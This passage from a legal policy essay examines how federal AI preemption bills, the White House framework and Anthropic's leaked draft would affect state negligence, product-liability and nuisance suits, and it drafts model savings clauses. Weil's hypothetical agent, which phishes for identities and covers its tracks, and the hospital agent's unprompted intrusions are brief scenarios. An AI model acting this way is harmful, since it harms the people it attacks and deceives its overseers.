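The paper also claims that the exception would have saved nothing. It argues that AI usually replaces a person, and a person is not a "system". The bill also defined AI to include any system that makes recommendations or decisions even "in part", which would leave almost no software to compare it with.

In Suit A, the hospital could cite, as a comparison, an ordinary program that collects prices from suppliers' websites. Negligence law also requires reasonable care from that program's maker. But if the program recommends the cheapest supplier, it may count as AI under the bill, and the hospital would need another comparison.

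The paper omits a more generous reading, under which a judge could ask whether the state's rule *would* apply in the same way to a comparable system, whether or not anyone sells one. Negligence law easily passes that test. Judges usually avoid reading an exception so that it saves nothing, so "nothing" is probably too strong. The paper's warning that companies could program cars to drive past schools at 90 miles an hour, immune from state speeding laws, depends on a court choosing the harshest reading at every step.

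Even so, the wording favored developers on whether a court should look at the general duty or at what it demands of one defendant, the question that divides *Cohen* from *Morales*. The exception distinguished the general law from the requirement imposed under it, and applied the "same manner" test to the requirement. In Suit B, product liability law applies to every manufacturer, but a requirement to repeat safety checks every 20 messages applies only to products that hold conversations. Suit C would have been most at risk of preemption, since the order would restrict a model's hacking abilities and the state itself would be enforcing the law.

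The structure of the rule of construction was worse. It saved any law that met four descriptions, joined by "and":

- (A) its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or help companies deploy it;
- (B) its primary purpose and effect is to streamline permits and similar procedures so that people adopt AI faster;
- (C) it imposes no substantive requirement on AI, apart from federal ones and the general ones described above;
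- (D) it imposes no fee or bond, apart from reasonable ones that treat AI like comparable systems.

If a law had to meet all four, negligence law would have failed, because no court developed it to help companies deploy AI. If any one was enough, (D) would have saved most state AI laws, since a law that charges no fee satisfies it. Congress is very unlikely to have wanted either result. A judge would have had to read a different structure into the sentence, perhaps by treating (A) and (B) as separate exceptions and (C) and (D) as the conditions for everything else.

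The moratorium would have barred states only from enforcing their laws, whereas the June 2026 discussion draft also used the verbs "establish" and "continue in effect", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Under the moratorium, a state could therefore have kept a law on its books and enforced it after ten years. That would have been little help to the hospital or the parents, because most states give an injured person less than ten years to sue.

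A developer would have had trouble arguing conflict preemption, because the statute contained no federal safety scheme for a lawsuit to obstruct. The only purpose the developer could have cited was freeing AI from state rules. Airlines have defeated lawsuits, including Rabbi Ginsberg's, by citing a deregulatory purpose, but plaintiffs would have quoted Justice Kavanaugh's warning in *Montgomery* about a "black hole". Forty state attorneys general made much the same complaint in a letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee document, that said the bill would leave Americans "entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI".

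### The White House framework

Republicans tried again on November 20, 2025, this time by adding a preemption provision to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. In *AI Federalism*, an essay published that week, Bullock (2025) argued for pairing preemption with substantive federal policy.

President Trump then acted without Congress. His December 11 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, and warned states with "onerous" laws that they could lose some federal broadband funding, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Neither measure has much effect on private lawsuits. The Justice Department can challenge a statute such as SB 53, but an executive order not backed by a statute gives a developer no preemption defense against the hospital.

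The order also asked two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, to recommend legislation. A speaker on Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described their short 2026 outline as very broad preemption with "very little in the way of federal policy". Mowshowitz, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, was somewhat more positive, because Kratsios and Sacks accept that policy has to go through Congress and that a few child safety rules are not enough to support a ban on all state AI laws.

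The outline has conflicting implications for lawsuits. In *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, a statement from Brad Carson's group, MacKenzie objects that the outline would shield AI companies from liability under state and federal law. Carson called the proposal "Mad Max for the AI industry". MacKenzie also acknowledges that the White House wants generally applicable laws to apply to AI.

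Both descriptions can be true, because the outline recommends that states not penalize developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. The recommendation would have little effect on Suit A, since the wholesaler who sent out the agent did nothing unlawful. In Suit C, criminals carried out all 14 attacks, so the developer would rely on the recommendation. The attorney general could reply that an order to add safeguards is not a penalty, and that the state is suing over the developer's own decision to keep selling access.

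Anyone drafting a statute from that recommendation would also have to decide whether "penalize" includes damages. If it does, a claim like the one over the Florida State University shooting would end before a jury could consider whether OpenAI had been careless. Congress gave gun makers similar protection, but with six exceptions.

### The Blackburn bill

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the amendment that removed the moratorium in 2025. Her own TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In exchange, it would create new federal liability for AI companies and preserve generally applicable law. Its savings clause gives "a body of common law" as an example of what it preserves.

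Those five words settle whether "generally applicable" law includes duties made by judges, which the FRONTIER Act leaves open. They may also settle whether a court should consider those duties as a body of law or one application at a time. Negligence is a body of law, and a verdict that one developer should have monitored its agent is only an application of it. If Congress saves the body of law, a developer will struggle to argue that each application loses protection because it affects an AI company.

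Suits A and B would probably survive. The wrongful-death statute behind Suit B covers deaths of every kind, so it should count as generally applicable. The hospital's losses are also far below what most bills treat as a catastrophe, so the preemption language may not cover its claim in the first place.

Suit C is harder because the preemption and the savings clause seem to cover the same order. The clause preserves public nuisance claims because they are part of the common law. But an order requiring a developer to get an outside tester's approval, because criminals could use its model against a city's water supply, looks very much like a state rule on catastrophic risk. The attorney general could argue that Congress saved nuisance law with its usual remedies. The developer could argue that Congress would not bar a legislature from setting such a rule but let a single judge impose it. An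 order limited to identity checks would be easier to defend.

The bill's new federal claim would give victims another route to compensation. Plaintiffs can normally plead a federal claim alongside a state claim, although they cannot recover twice for the same loss. A developer might argue that the federal claim shows Congress wanted one national standard for AI products, but that would be a poor reading of a bill that also preserves the common law. The argument has some basis in *Silkwood*, where the Supreme Court allowed state damages partly because Congress had given nuclear victims no federal remedy.

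The parents would still have to decide whether to plead a federal claim. If they do, the developer can normally move the case to federal court. If they don't, they can stay in state court but lose any advantages Congress gave the federal claim, such as a definition of a defect that is easier to meet.

### Anthropic's framework and its leaked draft

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published one position on preemption and circulated another. Its framework for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026), says that Congress should preempt state law only if there is a rigorous federal regime, and then only for particular functions, such as "catastrophic-risk testing of covered models", licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Outside those functions, it says, federal law should not "displace state law by implication" or preempt "state statutory or common-law claims".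 It also says that courts should resolve ambiguity in favor of the states. A shorter companion page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that preemption "should be surgical".

The framework is a better model for a savings clause than most of the bills. It covers both statutory and common-law claims. The words "by implication" are aimed at conflict preemption, which defeated the plaintiff's claim in Geier. The framework also says that compliance should not itself provide "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability", so compliance would only be evidence for the jury to weigh.

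The opening phrase is the weak point, because it limits the protection to what falls outside the functions that Congress occupies, and testing is one of those functions. The hospital in Suit A says that the developer never tested its agent for unprompted intrusions. The developer would argue that this claim falls inside the occupied function, since two of the framework's four risk categories are offensive cyber operations and loss of control. The hospital has a good answer, which is that $40 million in damage to one hospital is far short of a catastrophe, and that a developer can notice an agent guessing passwords without a catastrophic-risk test. The hospital can also rely on the second half of its claim, about monitoring after release. But the FRONTIER Act is safer for this plaintiff, because its three subjects do not include testing as such.

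On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child safety and civil rights laws alone. The preempted subjects are close to those of the FRONTIER Act.

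*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement to critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability", that it favors the states when its language is ambiguous, and that its threshold for catastrophic risk "does not absolve companies of liability". Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, mainly because he did not think the draft offered the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had set as its condition for preemption.

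If Cimino's description is right, suits A and B would survive, and some features that critics dislike would make the damages claims safer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, complains that the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, and that evaluators could certify themselves. A developer would then have no federal finding to set against a jury's verdict. A federal court asked to block a model would also decide every question "without deference" to the evaluators, so it would be odd if a state jury had to defer to an evaluator's report.

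Under the draft, the government could block a model only if Commerce persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, and Hashim says it also stops state legislatures and courts from doing so on catastrophic-risk grounds. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the bill "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting frontier development.

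A bill can preserve common-law liability and still take away a common-law remedy. In *Ouellette*, the Supreme Court found no evidence that Congress wanted to treat damages and court orders differently, but this draft would supply that evidence. In Suit C, the draft would take away the order restricting the model, but the state could probably still recover the $6 million it spent restoring service. The state would also have a reasonable claim to the $25 million for strengthening its utilities, since paying for that work does not suspend anything.

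The attorney general's best chance would be to avoid arguing catastrophic risk. The state could rely only on the 14 attacks that had already happened, which cost far less than $1 billion, and ask for identity checks instead of a suspension. But if the state's own expert testifies that the next attack might poison the water of 200,000 people, the developer will say that the state is seeking an order on catastrophic-risk grounds. If that argument succeeds, a judge could restrict a model that causes moderate harm but not one that might cause enormous harm.

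There is a reasonable argument for giving that decision to one federal court, since fifty state courts could impose fifty sets of conditions on the same model, and a mistaken order could cut off customers across the country. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse". But the arrangement is fair only if the federal process works quickly. Under the draft, only Commerce could start that process, so a state whose utilities were under attack would have to persuade federal officials to sue. The court would also have to consider an order's harm to the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin points out that the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

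After the criticism, Cimino said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He said the company wanted states to keep an important role in two areas: standards for evaluators and a lab's capacity to shut down a model. Neither would clearly preserve Suit C. Even if a state can require developers to be able to shut down a model, its courts may not be able to order a shutdown.

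Anthropic's position may still be changing. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summed up as "a federal floor, not a ceiling". A real floor would let states demand more than the federal minimum, though a drafter would still have to say whether a state court can order a model off the market. On December 7 Amodei said that he had not read Anthropic's draft and that the team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). The draft's wording is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic wants, but congressional offices already have it and can copy it.

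### The Senate's plan for a federal duty of care

Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another Senate bill. They had published no text by September 14, when Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report based on accounts from Senate aides and others involved. The bill would create a federal duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

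Victims probably could not sue a developer for breaching a federal "duty of care" unless Congress said so, even though the term comes from negligence law. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, the Supreme Court has refused to infer a private right to sue from a federal statute without evidence that Congress intended one. A bill that created the duty but did not mention lawsuits would most likely leave enforcement to the government, so the hospital and the parents would still need their state claims.

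A federal duty can help with those claims. Many states treat the breach of a safety statute as proof of carelessness, or at least evidence of it, if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. In *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), families who blamed a drug for birth defects used an alleged violation of federal drug law to support their negligence claim, although the federal statute gave them no right to sue. The Supreme Court held that relying on a federal standard was not enough to bring the claim into federal court.

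The same duty can also displace a state claim that asks for more. Suppose the $2 million monitoring system in Suit A would reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. If only catastrophes count, the system is worth

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year,

which is half its cost, so a developer could reasonably decide that the federal duty does not require it. State negligence law also counts ordinary attacks. On the hospital's figures, preventing those is worth $3.2 million a year, so a jury could find that leaving out the same system was careless.

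The senators have not published the wording that would determine whether the jury may do so. If the bill preempted AI safety requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal duty, the hospital would probably lose, because the state duty would require a precaution that the federal one does not. If the bill preempted only state statutes on frontier AI, the claim would survive express preemption. If it preempted "state AI laws" without defining them, both sides would again argue over whether negligence law counts as an AI law when the defendant makes AI.

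A developer could also argue for field preemption, in which a court infers that Congress meant to leave no room for state law on a subject. That argument is weak when a statute covers only catastrophic risks, since most injuries from AI are not catastrophes. It would be stronger against Suit C if the state asked a court to restrict a model because of the danger to a whole city. But *Silkwood* allowed the jury to award damages even in nuclear safety.

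The power to block releases could matter more than the duty of care. According to Stan, Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts who would test and verify their models. If officials approved particular safeguards and forbade the developer to change them, the scheme would resemble the one in *Riegel*. If they only chose not to block a model, their decision would be much narrower. They might have checked whether the model helps people make biological weapons and never considered how it talks to a teenager with epilepsy.

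The negotiators are also running out of time. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, as Parekh notes, and bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Blackburn bill would then have to reintroduce them, and could change the wording.

### The drafts compared

In the table, "survives" and "barred" mean the more likely result under each design's preemption and savings provisions. Conflict preemption could still defeat a claim marked "survives". Suit C is a claim only for the order restricting the model, not for money.

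| Design | Suit A: negligence | Suit B: product liability | Suit C: nuisance order | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful, and the most exposed of the three | "Law or regulation" may not reach tort duties, but the exception for general laws is badly drafted |
| White House framework | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | General laws would stay, but developers would get protection when others misuse their models |
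| Ball's draft | Survives | Survives | Survives | Preemption covers four subjects; the warning claim in Suit B touches one |
| June 2026 discussion draft | Survives | Survives | Survives | The savings clause names common-law remedies |
| FRONTIER Act | Survives | Survives; warning claim doubtful if it concerns catastrophic risk | Doubtful; survives if limited to identity checks | Three subjects; an outside tester's approval resembles an audit |
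| Blackburn bill | Survives | Survives | Doubtful | "A body of common law", beside preemption of state rules on catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Survives | Survives | Barred if the state relies on catastrophic risk; otherwise doubtful | Preserves common-law liability but limits who may suspend a model |
| Senate plan | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | No published wording on how the federal duty would affect state claims |

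## Deciding whether to keep tort claims, and writing the clause to match

Many of these drafts are ambiguous about lawsuits because their sponsors have not said plainly what should happen to those suits. Congress could keep tort claims against AI developers, narrow them so that they interfere less with federal rules, or replace them with another way of compensating victims. Each choice has serious supporters and needs a different savings clause.

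### Keeping the claims

Federal disclosure and audit duties do not compensate anyone. If the developer in Suit A breached them, it would pay a fine to the government, and the hospital would still bear its $40 million loss.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, adds an argument about deterrence in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). He points out that a regulator has to judge how dangerous a technology is before writing rules for it, and experts disagree deeply about AI. Damages depend on the harm that actually occurs, so a developer whose models prove safe pays little. Liability also protects people like the hospital in Suit A, which was never a customer and so couldn't put pressure on the developer by switching to another chatbot.

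Weil concedes that negligence law does this imperfectly. After a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but ignore whether the trip was worth the risk or the car was needlessly heavy. Weil expects courts to ask only whether AI developers used well-established safety practices, and not whether they should have built such a system at all. A victim may also be unable to name any precaution that would have prevented the harm. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to steal identities through phishing emails and cover its tracks.

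A savings clause would preserve this gap along with the claims. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill to close it. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human and neither the user nor any company that modified the system had intended or could have foreseen it. Courts can also close such gaps. In the mid-twentieth century they adopted strict product liability partly because plaintiffs struggled to prove negligence, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), although the rules for design and warning defects later drifted back toward negligence. The word "existing" in the June draft's savings clause could prevent courts from closing gaps this way.

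Lawsuits also uncover facts. In Suit B, the parents may learn that the safeguards failed in 25 percent of long conversations only because a judge orders the developer to hand over its test results. The Supreme Court cited this benefit in *Wyeth*, noting that tort suits reveal unknown drug hazards. But most cases settle, often on confidential terms, so the public may never see the evidence.

The Trump administration has itself come to rely on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That view should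 lead the administration to want a strong savings clause, yet the White House's March 2026 framework would shield developers when someone else misuses their models.

### Narrowing them

The usual objection to keeping every claim is that juries in fifty states could undo the uniformity that developers bargained for. Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas legal scholar Weil was answering, worries that inconsistent liability rules would hurt small developers most and that judges lack the technical expertise to apply them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the cost of modern tort law a "litigation tax" that delays better products.

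Weil replies that the elements of negligence are much the same in every state. Under strict liability, a developer does not have to comply with different state rules, because it pays for the harm it causes. This is a good answer for damages, since a developer can run safety checks every 20 messages if one jury wants that and another is satisfied with 50. But court orders can contradict each other, and the reply deals poorly with those.

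Industry's evidence also has little to do with verdicts. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and a study projecting that Colorado's AI statute would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs. A court blocked enforcement of that statute in April 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Congress could preempt every law of this kind and leave negligence claims intact. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons 2025) opposes special rules for AI on the ground that general legal principles already govern harmful conduct. That argument supports saving ordinary tort claims, but not saving the Rhode Island bill.

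The argument about hindsight is stronger. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those asked in advance thought the precaution worthwhile, but more than half of those told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking it.

Hindsight could easily change the result in a case like Suit A. Monitoring costs $2 million a year and would protect against a $40 million loss, so it is worth buying only if it cuts the yearly chance of an attack by more than 5 percentage points. Suppose the evidence available beforehand pointed to a cut of 3 points, which would make the monitoring worth

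0.03 × $40 million = $1.2 million a year.

The developer was right not to buy the monitoring. But a jury that has just heard how the agent wrecked a hospital's systems may believe the monitoring would have cut the risk by 8 points, value it at $3.2 million, and find the developer negligent.

Congress could reduce this problem by giving some weight to a federal finding made before anyone was hurt, but that would help only if officials had examined the precaution in dispute. Bullock argues that preemption should be about as broad as the federal policy that accompanies it, so Congress might displace state whistleblower laws for AI workers if it enacted its own. By the same logic, a federal duty to publish a safety plan is a weak reason to limit claims over careless testing.

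### Replacing lawsuits with a fund

Congress has twice replaced much of ordinary tort law for an industry because it feared that lawsuits would drive companies out. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a fund that compensates people injured by certain vaccines. A 75-cent tax on each dose, for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the fund. An injured person files a claim against the government in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims and does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

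A table in the program's regulations lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must begin. For example, if a severe allergic reaction begins within four hours of a tetanus shot, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Someone with an unlisted injury has to prove causation. The fund pays medical costs, lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It also pays claimants' lawyers, even for many claims that fail. It has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988.

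In return, victims lose some of their rights against manufacturers. They must go to the fund first, but they can generally reject its award and sue. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the act bars every claim that a manufacturer should have designed a vaccine differently. Victims can still sue over a badly made batch and, in some cases, over inadequate warnings.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents, keeps lawsuits but changes who pays and how much. The operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, that makes about $16 billion available. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has promised to consider further help if the money runs out.

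Since 1988, any suit over a nuclear accident has been a federal claim, decided mostly under the law of the state where the accident happened. But several federal appeals courts have held that federal radiation limits define the duty of care, so a plant that stayed within them was not negligent. Plaintiffs cannot win punitive damages if the federal government would have to pay them. After the most serious accidents, operators give up several defenses, including the argument that they were not at fault.

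*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove fault. The law would cap payments and, as in nuclear law, direct claims at one responsible party. This would fit an attack that wrecked hundreds of hospitals better than Suit B. A vaccine table works because doctors see the same few injuries repeatedly, while a chatbot can contribute to harm in too many ways to list.

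The nuclear scheme also has far more contributors than an AI fund would. Suppose there are six frontier developers. The one responsible for an accident has $1 billion in insurance, and all six must contribute up to $2 billion each. The fund would have

$1 billion + (6 × $2 billion) = $13 billion,

so after a $52 billion catastrophe it could pay victims 25 cents on the dollar. That might still be more than they would get from a bankrupt developer. But if Congress barred their lawsuits before the fund held any money, they could end up with neither. Another federal program, for people injured by emergency medical products, has paid only a small fraction of the thousands of claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, even though the manufacturers are largely immune from suit.

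### Bills that would change liability directly

Other bills would change liability without a broad deal on preemption. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, on June 12, 2025. It would protect a developer from lawsuits over its AI's errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use the AI in their work. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the instructions that configure the product and a "model card", which the U.S. Senate text defines as a description of the product's training data, test methods, performance, limitations and safeguards.

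The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025), in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, denies that this is "blanket immunity" and emphasizes that professionals remain responsible for their advice. That responsibility would help a patient whose doctor carelessly trusted a wrong dose. But if the doctor checked the answer properly and could not have spotted the error, the doctor was not negligent, and the patient might recover nothing from anyone. The test suits would be unaffected because none involves a licensed professional. PolicySoup's tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee.

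The AI LEAD Act would make suing easier. Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) wrote it to treat AI systems as products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compared AI developers to the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures a child.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal claim for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous defects. In Suit B, it would settle whether a chatbot is a product. The parents would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and the repeated safety checks might count as one. The developer could not easily argue that the danger was obvious, because the bill presumes that risks are not obvious to users under 18. Plaintiffs would have four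 years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

A drafting error might prevent the hospital in Suit A from suing. The bill defines harm to include financial injury and claimants to include companies, but the section that lists who may sue names only the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The attorney general in Suit C could sue and ask for an injunction.

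The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and would let states adopt stronger protections, so it offers developers no preemption bargain. Durbin introduced it on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, 2025). No report describes a committee vote. Like the RISE Act, it will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

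Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, released a liability proposal on October 7, 2026, called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under that rule, the hospital in Suit A would no longer have to prove that monitoring was worth its cost, which would also remove the hindsight problem. The CLAIM Act is still a discussion draft.

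A narrower bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The attorney general alleges a similar failure in Suit C. The bill includes criminal as well as civil liability, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

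Democrats are preparing bills on AI testing and company liability for January, when they take control of Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). If Congress combines one of these bills with preemption, the sponsors should specify whether the new federal claim adds to state claims or replaces them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, wrote its model bill to supplement state tort law.

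### Losing a statute that proves negligence

A bill that preempts a state safety statute can make negligence harder to prove, even if it preserves every negligence claim. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is itself a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff usually has to show that the legislature passed the statute to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people in the plaintiff's position. The jury then doesn't have to weigh the cost of the precaution, because the legislature has already decided that companies must take it. The plaintiff still has to prove that the violation caused the harm.

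State courts differ in how much weight they give a statutory violation. New York courts treat an unexcused violation of a state statute as negligence. California courts presume negligence, but the defendant can try to rebut the presumption. In Illinois, a violation is evidence of negligence that a jury may accept or reject.

The larger version of Suit A, in which an agent attacks 30 hospitals and kills 60 patients, shows what plaintiffs could lose through preemption. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If this developer's framework promised to test every agent for unprompted intrusions and the developer skipped the test, the families could argue that it broke a statute meant to prevent this kind of catastrophe. If Congress preempted that statute, the judge could no longer tell the jury that breaking it was negligent. The families' claim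 would survive, but their experts would have to persuade the jury that a careful developer would have run the test.

The original Suit A would lose much less. SB 53 targets catastrophes, so a court might well decide that its framework duty was not meant to prevent a $40 million loss at one hospital. In New York and Illinois, developers could also argue that legislators who barred private suits under their AI statutes did not want juries to treat a violation as negligence.

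The federal duty could take the state statute's place, as federal safety rules often do in state courts. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to follow their published plans, so the families could cite the same failure to follow a plan as a violation of the federal statute. But the preemption would start at least a year before the federal plans were due. If an accident happened in between, the developer might not have violated any safety statute that a court could still apply.

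A duty to report incidents to the government is a weaker substitute. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court let a patient claim that a manufacturer should have reported problems with its pain pump to the Food and Drug Administration. In *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), Arizona's highest court held that state law imposed no such duty, because the FDA did not have to pass the reports on to patients. A plaintiff would have the same difficulty suing a developer that failed to report earlier break-ins to the Commerce Department.

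Congress can remove much of this uncertainty by stating how courts should treat a violation. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation counts as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. That provision applies only to the federal claims the bill creates, so a preemption bill would need a similar sentence for state claims.

### Three model clauses

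The clauses below assume a bill that preempts state statutes on disclosure, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. Where possible, they use terms that courts have already interpreted. Just Security criticizes the White House framework for using "undue burden" as its test for preempting a state law, because the term has no settled meaning in preemption cases.

A sponsor who wants to keep the claims could write:

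> (a) Nothing in this Act, and no rule, license or assessment under it, preempts, expressly or by implication, any claim or remedy under State common law or a generally applicable State statute, including one on wrongful death, product liability, nuisance or unfair business practices.
>
> (b) Subsection (a) protects a suit by a private person or a government for damages, abatement or an injunction, even if the suit concerns how a developer designed, trained, tested or released a model.
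>
> (c) No court may require a developer to do what a federal rule or order forbids.
>
> (d) Compliance with this Act is evidence of reasonable care but is not a defense and creates no presumption. A court may give a violation of this Act the same effect as a violation of a State safety statute.
>
> (e) This section applies to suits filed before or after enactment and remains in force after the preemption in section [X] expires.

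"Nothing in this Act" applies to the whole statute, not just one section, so if the bill also gives licensed verifiers immunity, the sponsor has to list that immunity as an exception or delete it. The clause mentions rules, licenses and assessments because of *Durnell*, where an agency's approval of one product defeated a claim. "By implication" covers conflict preemption, which a savings clause has to rule out clearly after *Geier*.

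The clause protects a "claim or remedy" because a bill can preserve a claim and still forbid the court order the plaintiff wants. The list of statutes covers the wrongful-death act behind Suit B. "Applies generally" excludes SB 53 and the other statutes the bargain is meant to displace. It also excludes a tort statute written specifically for AI, such as the Rhode Island bill, so a sponsor who wants to keep such laws should name them.

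Subsection (b) protects the order in Suit C. The subsection's last words prevent a developer from defeating the hospital's claim by calling it a rule about AI development. Under subsection (c), the only conflict that still defeats a claim is a direct contradiction between state and federal duties. Without this exception, a developer that obeyed a federal order to withdraw a safety feature might have to pay damages for withdrawing it.

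Under subsection (d), the jury can consider a developer's compliance and give it whatever weight it deserves. The subsection's last sentence lets plaintiffs use a violation of the federal act as they would have used a violation of the preempted state statute. Subsection (e) protects cases like *Raine*, which families filed before any preemption bill passed. The savings clause has to outlast the preemption because the federal duties may continue after the preemption ends, and developers could still argue that lawsuits conflict with those duties.

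A sponsor who is more worried about uniformity and hindsight could narrow the claims:

> (a) A State court may award damages or the cost of abating a nuisance against a developer under the common law or a generally applicable statute. It may not order a developer to change how it trains, tests or first releases a covered model.
>
> (b) A developer is not liable for omitting a precaution if the Secretary considered that precaution and found, in a published decision made after public comment, that it would make the model less safe.
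>
> (c) If a developer complied with a federal rule on the specific risk that harmed the plaintiff, the court shall presume reasonable care. The plaintiff may rebut this presumption by a preponderance of the evidence. The presumption does not protect a developer that withheld or misstated important information, and a State court may decide whether the developer did so.
>
> (d) Nothing else in this Act preempts, expressly or by implication, a claim that subsection (a) allows.
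>
> (e) The limits in this section do not apply to suits filed before enactment. They end three years after enactment, but subsections (b) and (c) still apply to what a developer did before then.

Subsection (a) treats money awards and court orders separately because a developer that pays damages can still sell one model everywhere. "Generally applicable statute" again covers wrongful-death and product liability acts. "The cost of abating a nuisance" preserves the $25 million in Suit C, which the word "damages" might not cover. The words "first releases" allow an order on identity checks, because those checks apply to customers of a model already on sale, but the state would have to drop its demand for an outside tester's approval.

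Subsection (b) gives developers a complete defense only when a federal official has examined the disputed precaution and found it harmful. The finding must be "published" and made "after public comment," so states and injured people can challenge its reasoning before it blocks any lawsuit. The phrase "less safe" excludes decisions based on cost, so the hospital could still sue if the Secretary declined to require monitoring because it was too expensive.

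Subsection (c) addresses hindsight only when a federal rule covers "the specific risk", so a rule on biological weapons would not help the developer in Suit B. "A preponderance of the evidence" means more likely than not, the ordinary standard in civil cases, so the presumption will mainly decide close cases. The subsection authorizes state courts to apply the exception for false information, so that developers cannot use *Buckman* to argue that federal law preempts it.

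Subsection (d) prevents a developer from using conflict preemption to get more protection than the clause provides. Subsection (e) ends only "the limits" because, if the whole section expired, the permission to sue in subsection (a) would expire with it. Developers keep the benefit of subsections (b) and (c) for conduct before the limits expire, since it would be unfair to punish them for relying on a federal decision.

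If Congress prefers to replace the claims, it should do so only for harm that a fund actually covers:

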